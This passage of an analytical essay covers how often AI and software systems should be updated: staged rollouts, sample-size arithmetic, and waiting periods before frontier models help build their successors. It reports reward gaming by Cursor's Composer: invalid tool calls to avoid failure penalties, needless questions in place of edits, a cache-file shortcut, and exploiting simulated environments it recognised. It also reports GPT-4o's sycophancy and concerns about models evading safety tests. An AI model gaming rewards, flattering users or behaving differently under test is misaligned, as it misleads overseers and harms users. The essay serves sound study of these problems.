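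Live data is also especially noisy. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which helped with the training, explains in the Sequoia Capital interview that in simulation Cursor can have the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and compare the attempts. With a real user, the model normally makes only one attempt. Jackson and colleagues therefore need large batches for Composer. They also worry that training on older data would push some behaviours past the point where they help.

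When Cursor trains in simulation, it accepts some stale data from older versions of the model. Waiting for perfectly fresh data would leave about half the computing capacity idle, so training continues while older versions finish their tasks. Dzhulgakov suggests that this may reduce the quality of learning by a few percent, but that the added speed more than makes up for it. If stale data does no more harm in live learning, a short delay before release would do little damage.

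How quickly feedback arrives also limits how often updates are useful. A user accepts or rejects a Tab suggestion almost at once. Composer gets a response within about an hour, and Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to come every few hours or less often as tasks get longer. Cassano's team was trying to shorten the update cycle but expected to lengthen it again as feedback slowed.

As described earlier, such feedback led Tab to make 21% fewer suggestions, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users therefore accepted roughly as many suggestions as before for the same number of requests (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). The main improvement was that Tab interrupted them less often with suggestions they didn't want.

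### How the models exploited their rewards

In a simplified version of Tab's reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user accepts, the average reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by staying silent when p is below 25%, as Cursor intended.

Composer's reward accidentally encouraged a similar kind of avoidance. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid call to a tool, such as one for reading files or running commands. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. If success scored 1 and failure scored −1, attempting a task with a 20% chance of success would score −0.6 on average, whereas an invalid call would score 0. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

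In the second case, Composer avoided risky edits by asking the user questions. A question is often the right response to an unclear request, but the reward never penalised the model for code it didn't write. The share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that learning from real users makes such faults easier to catch, because users complain when the model doesn't help, so each exploit works like a bug report. The argument is weaker for behaviour that seems reasonable in any one conversation, such as asking a question. Cursor caught that problem by monitoring how often the model edited code.

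Slower updates would give the people watching such a measure more time to respond. Suppose each update reduced the editing rate by 2%. With an update every five hours, the rate would fall by about 9% in a day and by half in a week. With one update a week, it would fall by only 2% before anyone had to decide on the next. But a company that updates only once a week may leave a fault in place for days after finding it, unless it releases repairs or restores an older version between scheduled updates.

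### What the pre-release test costs and what it can miss

Cursor hasn't published how much of the five hours the test takes. If it took half an hour, removing it would allow 11% more updates per day. If it took an hour, the gain would be 25%, and if it took two, 67%. Tab's shorter cycle can't be used to estimate the test's share, because Tab is a much smaller model with faster feedback.

The test probably takes up a modest part of the total time. It runs automatically, and many tasks can run at once on different machines. Dzhulgakov describes simulated coding sessions of five to ten minutes, though some take longer. With enough machines, a test made of these sessions could finish in well under an hour. Collecting billions of tokens, waiting for users to respond and retraining a large model must take up much of the rest. The old version can also keep collecting data during the test, although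 that data will be one update behind.

The test checks more than whether code runs. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from its engineers' sessions. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two well-known public benchmarks, and the instructions are much shorter and vaguer. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes further tests of how well the model follows instructions, responds to interruptions and avoids editing code when the user only asked a question. A model that asked too many questions could do well on that last test. The tests it lists measure the quality of the model's work and don't cover misuse.

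Some qualities are hard to test. Even for the later model, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports that existing benchmarks poorly capture communication style and whether the model puts in the right amount of effort. That model also found ways around its simulated training tasks. In one task that required rebuilding a deleted function, it recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file. Monitoring tools revealed this, but a score based only on the finished code would have counted it as a success.

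Models may also behave differently when they can tell that a setting is artificial. Cassano reports that Composer sometimes recognised a simulated environment and tried tricks there to earn more reward. A pre-release test could therefore be misleading about how the model treats real users. Cursor makes its tests more realistic by using a copy of the software its customers use, but no real customers react to the model's work in those tests.

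Testing each update can also miss small declines, which is a bigger problem when updates are frequent. Suppose a benchmark has 400 tasks and the model passes 60% of them. If each version attempts every task once, chance could easily move the difference between two versions by three percentage points. A real decline of one point per update would be hard to detect in any single test, but after a day of five-hour cycles it would add up to about five points. Running each task several times reduces the noise. Cursor could also compare each new version with one from a week or a month earlier, which would reveal a gradual decline without delaying every release.

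## What is lost when each update first reaches only a few users

Tests before release can't fully predict how real users will respond to an update, so many companies use staged release, starting with a small share of users. Microsoft calls each stage a ring, and in its online services the first ring is the team that develops the service. Microsoft's *Advancing safe deployment practices* explains that the purpose is to find faults while they affect few people. But everyone else waits longer for an update that may be better, as with the web shop's cap on new designs.

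### How many users it takes to detect a change

A company can compare users who have the update with a randomly chosen group who don't. Results in both groups vary by chance, so a small difference between small groups means little. A common rule of thumb for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16σ²/δ²

where δ is the smallest change the company wants to detect and σ² is the variance, which measures how much results differ from user to user. If each user either succeeds or fails and a share p of them succeed, σ² = p(1 − p). The 16 reflects two choices about errors. The company accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when the update changes nothing, and it wants an 80% chance of detecting a change of size δ. Those choices give 2·(1.96 + 0.84)², or about 15.7.

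Suppose ten million new users a day try a travel site and 10% of them book a room, so the variance σ² is 0.09. Detecting a fall of one percentage point takes 14,400 users in each group. If 1% of users get the update, it reaches 100,000 people a day, so its group is large enough in less than four hours. Detecting a gain of a tenth of a point, which is ten times smaller, takes 100 times as many users.

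| Change in booking rate | Users needed per group | Time at 1% exposure | Time at 50% exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 576 | 8 minutes | 10 seconds |
| 1 point | 14,400 | 3.5 hours | 4 minutes |
| 0.1 points | 1.44 million | 14 days | 7 hours |

These times assume that users arrive evenly and either book or leave immediately. A small first stage reveals large harms quickly and limits the losses. If the update lowers the booking rate by one percentage point, the site loses about 144 bookings in those first few hours, compared with 14,400 if everyone received it.

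The delay matters mainly when the gain is small. If an update raises the booking rate by 0.1 points, keeping it at 1% of users until the gain is measurable loses about 143,000 bookings. The site can reduce that loss to about 11,000 by testing the update in two stages. One day at 1% is enough to detect a fall of about 0.4 points. If no such fall appears, the site can give the update to half its users and measure the gain in another seven hours. But if the update does harm slightly too small to detect on the first day, the second stage could lose about 5,500 bookings.

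An 80% chance of detection may be too low for a safety check, since one harmful update in five would get through. Raising it to 99% takes about 33,000 users per group, or eight hours at 1% exposure, which is still a short wait for such a large site.

Detecting a fall in sales is much harder for a small company. The web shop described earlier has 10,000 visitors a day and sells to 4% of them. If an update reached only 1% of visitors, the shop would need about two months to detect a fall from 4% to 3%. At 50%, it would need little more than a day. A 1% stage is useful to the shop mainly for catching gross failures, such as a page that won't load.

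Rare harms can go unnoticed in a small first stage, even on a large site. If a fault affects one user in 100,000 on a site with 10 million daily users, releasing the update to 1% of them for a day produces one case on average, with a 37% chance of none. Full release would produce about 100 cases a day. A harm that takes a month of use to develop won't appear in a one-week stage, however many people take part.

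### Four rings at Microsoft

In *Safe Velocity*, Xia, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2019) describe how Microsoft runs a randomised comparison inside each ring, a method they call controlled rollout. The percentages in the table are relative changes, so a drop in the booking rate from 10% to 9% would count as a 10% fall.

| Ring | Users | Time in the ring | Size of change the ring can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
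| Developers and staff volunteers | Under 100 to several hundred | Days to a week | About 10% |
| Other employees | Hundreds to thousands | Up to a week | About 10% |
| Outside volunteers | Tens to hundreds of thousands | 2–4 weeks | About 1–3% |
| General public | Hundreds of thousands to millions | 2–4 weeks or longer | About 0.5% or less |

An update takes one to two and a half months, or longer, to go through all four rings. Keeping it in the smallest ring for longer helps little, because it reaches mostly the same people. For Office, a second week added only about 20% more users and lowered the smallest detectable change in a crash measure from 10% to about 8%.

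Xia and colleagues examined hundreds of rollouts of Office apps in 2018. In the first two rings, 35% of rollouts showed a significant change in a guardrail metric, a measure that an update shouldn't make worse, such as the crash rate. The change was detectable within three days in 79% of those cases and within seven days in the rest. They estimate a second week would have revealed such a change in only another 3% of rollouts. In the two larger rings, about 30% of rollouts still showed a significant change in a guardrail metric, usually of less than 10%.

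Some of these alarms were probably false. Xia and colleagues used a strict threshold that gave each measure a 1% chance of a false alarm, but an update with 20 independent measures would still have an 18% chance of at least one. Each false alarm can delay a harmless update while engineers investigate.

The comparison group also makes staged release faster. Microsoft's older process compared results before and after an update, so holidays, weekends and other new features also affected the results. It could reliably detect only changes of about 10% or more, and a team might wait weeks for enough comments from early users. Controlled rollout could rule out serious faults in an update within a week. This suggests that much of the older delay came from poor measurement. However, Xia and colleagues had all worked on the Microsoft team that runs these experiments, and they judged the older process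 largely from experience instead of testing the two side by side.

A company can also learn something from a small release that a full release would hide. When the Word team tried a new default view on Android phones, most of the volunteers who commented liked it. But while engagement rose among the 30% of users who edited documents, it fell among those who only read them. Users were also 13% more likely to switch views within five seconds of opening a document. The team redesigned the feature so that a document opened in the new view only if the user had last closed it in that view.

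### Whether fast teams are also stable

A long-running series of surveys seems to count against the assumption behind staged release, that slowing each update down makes it safer. DORA, a research programme that Google Cloud acquired in 2018, began surveying software teams in 2014. RedMonk (2025) sums up its best-known conclusion as "velocity enables stability", with the best teams releasing more often than the worst. One likely reason is that frequent releases are small. Engineers can find the cause of a failure more easily in a release with one change than in a release with 40.

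This is an argument against saving up changes for one large release, which an operator might otherwise do because of the theorems about batches. It doesn't apply to staged release, because a team can release ten changes a day and still send each one to 1% of users first.

DORA's latest figures come from its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals. The report replaced its old ranking, from low to elite performers, with seven team profiles. RDEL's *What are the seven team profiles of engineering delivery performance?* lists "pragmatic performers" and "harmonious high-achievers" as the largest, at 20% each. Both groups, together about two teams in five, combine speed with stability. Another 17% fit the profile "constrained by process".

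*DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI helps teams deliver more software but often reduces stability. Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because the pressure to move faster comes first and stability second.

Records from automated testing and release systems show a similar result and don't depend on self-reports. Powell and Schmitt (2026), in *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*, describe CircleCI's analysis of more than 28 million automated runs. Average throughput rose by 59%, but almost all of the gain went to the top teams. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026) adds that AI-driven changes broke more often and took longer to fix, although a small minority of teams increased both volume and stability. CircleCI sells tools for testing and releasing software, so it has an interest in concluding that testing and release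 are the bottleneck.

None of this shows that a slow team would become more stable by speeding up. Skilled engineers and good automated tests may make a team both fast and stable, and a team that copied only the speed could break things more often. DORA's survey answers are also self-reported and date quickly. In the interview *Anthropic Scion, Google Leaving DORA, and more with Jennifer Riggins* (Coelho, 2026), a technology journalist recalls that 61% of developers in the 2025 survey had never interacted with an AI agent. *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026) reports that DORA cancelled its 2026 survey and report, partly because an annual cycle was too slow.

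### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial with real users can also give a clear but wrong result. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, after a small A/B test in which users seemed to like the new version. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* likewise describes it as endorsing harmful statements.

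OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the model's sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests before release, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and positive signals from users, released the update, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

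The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. OpenAI watched early use over the following two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

A larger trial would probably not have helped. Suppose flattery raised the share of users who gave a thumbs-up from 10% to 11%. A trial with 14,400 users per group would probably detect this as an improvement, and a trial with a million would make OpenAI even more confident in it. A larger sample reduces random error, but it can't correct a measure that favours the wrong behaviour. A longer trial might have done better if users had grown tired of the flattery. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI says it focused too much on short-term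 feedback and didn't fully consider how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

A slower rollout could have reduced the number of people affected. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a release to just 1% would have reached five million people, enough to produce plenty of complaints. But those complaints would have helped only if OpenAI had treated them as a reason to stop, and it had already overruled its own testers' doubts.

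OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even if the A/B results look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let volunteers try some updates early and give direct feedback.

These checks need not slow improvement much. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, roughly one every ten weeks. An extra week of testing would delay each update by a week, but OpenAI could work on the next one in the meantime. Withdrawing a bad update can also remove useful changes. When OpenAI restored the old version, users lost any benefit from this update's changes meant to improve memory and provide fresher data.

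### When a small trial hides the benefit of exploring

Although the thumbs-up ratings made a bad update look good, a small trial can also make a good update look bad. This can happen in recommender systems, which choose what to show people in a feed. Suppose a viewer sees 100 videos a day and watches 30 of them. An update replaces one of the 100 with a little-known video, which the viewer has a 20% chance of watching instead of 30%. The viewer now watches 29.9 videos on average, a loss of a third of one percent. In return, the system learns which new videos are good and can later show them to everyone.

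If only 1% of users get an update that makes a video recommender explore more, each of them sees as many extra poor recommendations as in a full release, but together they find far fewer good videos than the whole audience would. The system then recommends those videos to everyone, which improves results equally for users with and without the update. The difference between the two groups therefore shows only the harm from exploring. A company that relied on this trial would reject the update even if a full release would have made every user better off. Adding more users to the trial would only measure this misleading difference more precisely.

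Ordinary A/B tests of exploration often show no effect on engagement or a negative one. In *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2023) divided the videos as well as the users on a large short-video platform at Google, so that what one group discovered didn't reach the other. They found that exploration helped more videos find an audience, and they linked having more such videos to a better long-term experience for users.

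The same difficulty affects any system that pools what it learns. If 1% of a company's delivery robots explore new streets and every robot uses the same map, the other 99% benefit from each shortcut without searching for it. The company could instead run the trial in a few cities, each with a separate map, but it would have only those few cities to compare, however many robots it owned.

### Approving future updates in advance

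An update to a medical device may have to wait for a regulator's review before it reaches any patient. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally requires a new submission to the Food and Drug Administration. A company that wanted to retrain its scan-reading software every few months could spend much of the year waiting for reviews.

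A predetermined change control plan avoids most of these repeat reviews. The company submits the plan with the device, describing the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test each one, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can release updates that follow it without another submission, as long as the device keeps its intended use. Congress gave the FDA explicit authority for such plans in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI devices two years later. The FDA had already authorised one device with a plan for future changes in February 2020: Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff take ultrasound images of the heart.

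Suppose the FDA approves a plan that lets a company retrain its tumour-detection software on images from new scanners, provided that each version still finds at least 90% of the tumours in a set of stored scans. The FDA has then in effect approved a range of possible versions instead of a single one. If a new review would take three months and the test takes two weeks, each improvement reaches patients two and a half months sooner.

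Testing on stored scans is also much faster than a staged release. To detect a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of tumours found, the rule of thumb requires about 576 patients with tumours in each group. If one patient in 100 has a tumour, a live comparison would need 57,600 patients per group. A stored collection can supply 576 known tumours at once, and both versions of the software can read the same scans. However, stored scans can't show how doctors respond to the new version, and the patients scanned may not resemble those at every hospital.

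A plan covers only changes the company foresaw. If the software turned out to be good at spotting a different disease, the company would need a new submission before selling it for that purpose. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that evaluators of continually learning models should also state how long their results are valid, which would put a time limit on any such approval.

Testing becomes harder if each hospital's copy of the software learns from its own patients. Wilf-Townsend points out that there could then be at least as many models as users, and that most users know far less than the developer about testing them. If a hospital doing 50 scans a day wanted to check its copy on 576 of its own patients with tumours, it would need more than three years to collect them.

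## Waiting periods for AI models that help build their successors

An AI company can be an adaptive system even if all its models are frozen. Staff use the newest model to write code and run experiments, the results go into the next model, and that model helps build the one after it. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026).

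Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI models help build their successors. In its extreme form, each model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this may soon be possible and would be dangerous.

A waiting period slows the loop by keeping each new model out of this research for a time. The web shop's cap on new designs slowed learning as a side effect of preventing harm, but a waiting period is partly meant to slow learning. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. By that reasoning, a company does more useful learning if its models gain ability more slowly while its staff learn more about controlling them.

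### What Amodei proposed and what Anthropic adopted

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies that build the most advanced models. The law would limit how fast capabilities can grow and require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company. It would also impose a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could lengthen substantially. During the wait, a company couldn't use a frontier model "with significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable.

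In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) quotes both this proposal and the shorter wait that Anthropic has adopted. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at improving the capabilities of future models.

Research continues during these 14 days. Staff can still use older models for any purpose and the new one for safety and security work, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*. Anthropic describes the wait as an experiment, and Amodei has said it may get longer.

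Anthropic also slowed other parts of its work. It delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also pushed back the full internal deployment of one model. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. According to Parekh, the pause will last until Anthropic has better classifiers, the software that detects misuse.

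Under the waiting period, a company could release a model to the public on the day training finished but would have to keep it out of research until the period ended. A pause in releases keeps the public from using a new model but still lets the company use it to build the next one.

### The most a wait could cost

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each model, and its research stops completely during the wait because nothing can replace the new model. A 60-day wait then lengthens each cycle by half, to 180 days. Over six generations, the company loses 360 days.

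Häggström makes the same kind of calculation for Anthropic's 14-day wait. He assumes that AI would be beyond human control after six more generations and that no progress happens during each wait, so the total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days. He considers both assumptions generous to Amodei and suspects that the real number of generations is smaller.

The cost of a fixed wait, as a share of the cycle, depends on how quickly the company can build models:

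| Days to build a model with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 60-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 134 (1.1 times as long) | 180 (1.5 times) |
| 60 | 74 (1.2 times) | 120 (2 times) |
| 30 | 44 (1.5 times) | 90 (3 times) |
| 10 | 24 (2.4 times) | 70 (7 times) |

A wait that hardly matters today could therefore become a serious limit if AI shortened the cycle to a few weeks. Amodei calls the wait "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop", after the rods that operators lower into a nuclear reactor to slow the reaction. The loop also differs from the simple problems in which a few well-timed updates work almost as well as constant updating, because a better model speeds up research, while the shop's best design doesn't help it find better designs faster.

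In practice the company would keep working during the wait, with its staff and the previous model. If they work at a share v of the speed they would reach with the new model, a wait of w days loses only

(1 − v)·w

days of progress per cycle. METR's finding suggests a rough minimum for v. If AI's help doubles the speed of research, staff with no AI at all would work at half speed, and a 60-day wait would lose 30 days. If the previous model let them work at 80% of full speed, it would lose 12.

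### Estimates from a model of AI progress

Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate the total delay in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using a simulation built by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. In the simulation, AI takes over more and more of the research until it reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for two earlier milestones in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

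| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days (60 to 90 for Lifland) | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days |

The 60-day wait delays superintelligence by only about a third of the 360 days given by the simple calculation. Gould and Bostock say this is because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

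As a simplified example, suppose the speed of research is proportional to the ability of the best model that staff may use, and that this ability doubles every 180 days with no wait. With a 60-day wait, staff always work with a model that is 60 days old. Once the growth rate settles, that model is about 17% less able than the newest one, so research is 17% slower and each doubling takes 218 days.

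Three doublings then take 654 days instead of 540, a delay of 114 days. With a 14-day wait, staff use a model only 5% behind the new one, and the delay is 28 days. The older model does most of the work the new one would have done, but the small loss recurs for as long as models help build their successors. This may be why the delays in the table are longer for the later milestones.

Lifland's estimates assume that the wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. He calls this generous, and it probably is, because Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities. The figures are medians of wide distributions, so the actual delay could be much shorter or longer.

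The AI Futures Project's simulation, as Bodkin (2026) describes it in *AI Takeoff*, assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year however fast AI improves. During a delay of 126 days, it would grow by more than 40%, which would help the company make up some of the lost time. The simulation also assumes that AI gets better at choosing experiments at a steady rate for each unit of progress.

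Bodkin changes the last of these assumptions. He argues that AI will be much slower to learn whether a good test result reflects real value, because that is hard to measure. In his version, AI can automate nearly all white-collar work by February 2029, compared with the AI Futures Project's median of July 2027. A slower takeoff would leave time for more waits, but each would lose less time because the older model would be closer to the newest. In the simplified example, if ability doubled every 360 days, 60-day waits would lose a total of 118 days over three doublings, almost the same as before.

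The estimates would be too low if progress came in jumps. If a new model could design experiments that its predecessor couldn't understand, the older model would be a poor substitute, and the loss would be closer to the result of the simple calculation.

### Why a six-week training delay may matter less than a 14-day wait

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining sets back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay happens once, and staff can keep improving their methods in the meantime. When training starts in January, it will use six more weeks of research than if it had started in November. The 14-day wait is shorter, but it recurs with every model.

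Amodei, however, calls the six weeks "very substantial" for a company whose American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind or ahead, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Both judgments can be right, because a company that starts training late may lose customers to a rival even if the delay hardly affects when AI becomes dangerous.

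Competition also limits what one company can achieve by waiting. Suppose Anthropic led its nearest rival by 30 days and waiting eventually delayed it by 37 days. If the rival didn't wait, the rival would end up a week ahead, and the most advanced AI in the world would arrive only 30 days later than it would have without Anthropic's wait. The estimate of 37 days applies to the whole field only if every leading company adopts the wait.

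### Whether the delay is long enough

Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not gain that much time, since a 60-day wait gains about four months.

A longer wait would gain more time. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Wang (2026) cites an AI Futures Project idea that only models trained at least nine months ago should help with AI research. In the simplified example, a nine-month wait would add about 14 months over three doublings. Amodei's proposal would let an agency lengthen the initial period of 60 to 90 days.

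Lifland supports waiting periods but wants more. He believes making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, longer than the United States' lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate one. Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon, where the only sensible thing is to stop the car. He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do.

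Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to control AI much more capable than people. If a year or two is enough, four months is a useful part of that time. If it takes decades, even a nine-month wait is far too short, and the main value of a 14-day wait may be the practice it gives companies and regulators, a benefit Lifland also mentions.

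### What the company can learn while it waits

Extra time improves safety only if people use it well. Amodei says the pretraining delay allowed Anthropic to move staff to security and monitoring, and that these staff found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Parekh adds that Anthropic's own models found many of them. This is a fairly direct example of useful learning, although Anthropic could have moved the staff without delaying pretraining.

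It is less clear what a company can learn about the new model itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, notes that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may do well on safety tests only because its training taught it to pass them. More days of testing help little if the tests can't detect the fault. Similarly, a larger trial would not have revealed that users' ratings favoured a flattering version of GPT-4o.

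A short wait, like a short stage of a staged release, can also miss faults that take time to develop. Wang expects more capable models to have problems that are harder to find quickly, for example in large groups of agents, on very long tasks or in models that build up memories.

Some faults may appear only in ordinary use. Bodkin quotes an argument by Tom Reed that, outside coding, most of the data needed for superintelligence will come only from using AI throughout the economy. If the same is true of the data needed for safety, a company that keeps a model from users loses some of the evidence it needs to make the model safe. This objection applies more to the pause in releases than to the waiting period, which by itself allows public use from the first day.

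### Starting the clock at public release

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, supports Amodei's proposal but would therefore forbid a company to use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. Companies could take as long as they needed to prepare a model for release, and the public version could refuse to help with advanced AI research.

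Patel argues that a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to build its successor. If a company's monitors can't catch a model helping a user make a weapon, they may also miss a group of agents tampering with the next model's training data. He expects companies to release less and less of what they build, because releasing a model takes a lot of work and the largest rewards will go to whoever reaches superintelligence first. His rule would give companies a reason to keep releasing models, and it would let the public and governments see what AI could do.

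Parekh's *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (2026) describes an Axios report that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models can be released safely. Patel's argument is convincing about monitoring, which a company needs whether it releases a model or only uses it internally, but weaker about deliberate misuse. A model may be unsafe to release because a determined stranger could trick it into designing a weapon, but trusted staff have no reason to do that.

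Yedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, supports Patel's condition but doubts that three months of trouble-free public use would be strong evidence that a model could safely help build its successor. Users mostly ask for help with their own work, so they would learn little about how the model behaves when it has access to a company's training systems. A version that refuses to do AI research would provide even less evidence. Yedidia would prefer to stop frontier development altogether.

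Patel's rule could also cause a delay longer than 90 days. If a company needed 45 days to prepare each model for release, staff would work with models at least 135 days old. In the simplified example, that raises the total loss over three doublings from 164 days to 236. Under this rule, Anthropic's pause in releases would keep its new models out of capability research until the pause ended.

Brinton (2026), in *If it's not safe for the public*, suggests letting companies use any model in their research as soon as it is publicly released. He estimates from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models averaged about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between late February and late September 2026. He accepts that his rule would not slow development enough on its own, but he thinks it would make progress more visible without costing companies much revenue.

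### Waiting under an auditor's supervision

Wang published her version in November, before Amodei's second essay. To start the waiting period, a company would send an auditor a hash, a short code that identifies one exact set of weights. The company could then use those weights only for safety testing until the period ended. The waiting period would initially last 10 days and might later rise to 90.

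| Proposal | Length | Clock starts | Forbidden during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first | After training | Using the model to improve future models' capabilities |
| Anthropic's own wait | 14 days | After training | The same |
| Patel | At least 90 days | At public release | Using the model to build its successor |
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | When the auditor receives the hash | Any internal use except safety testing |

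Wang's rule is broader than Anthropic's because it also covers everyday work such as writing ordinary software. It compares each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so small improvements would eventually add up and trigger the rule. If it covered only models significantly better than the version just before them, a company could make ten small improvements and never have to wait. In an emergency, the auditor could allow early use of one version, for instance to stop another model that was already causing damage.

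The company could continue training a model during the wait. Wang rejects a ban on this because a ban would encourage companies to submit fewer versions for testing and would let better methods pile up unused, so that capabilities might jump when training resumed.

Cotra leaves several choices open. A legislature would have to set the penalty for a company that wrongly claimed its model wasn't covered, and decide how quickly to review an auditor's emergency exception. The wait could last for a fixed number of days or until the model met some condition. A fixed period is easier to check, but a company could do very little testing during it. A condition would tie the delay to evidence, but only if researchers could agree on what evidence was good enough, and she argues that they can't yet.

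The start of the waiting period is also undecided. Wang's preferred rule gives each version its own waiting period, so any further training starts a new one. The period could instead start when a company submits an early version that resembles the final one. If the company submitted that version 60 days before it finished training, a 60-day wait would cause no delay, but testers would have spent that time examining a less capable model than the one the company was about to use.
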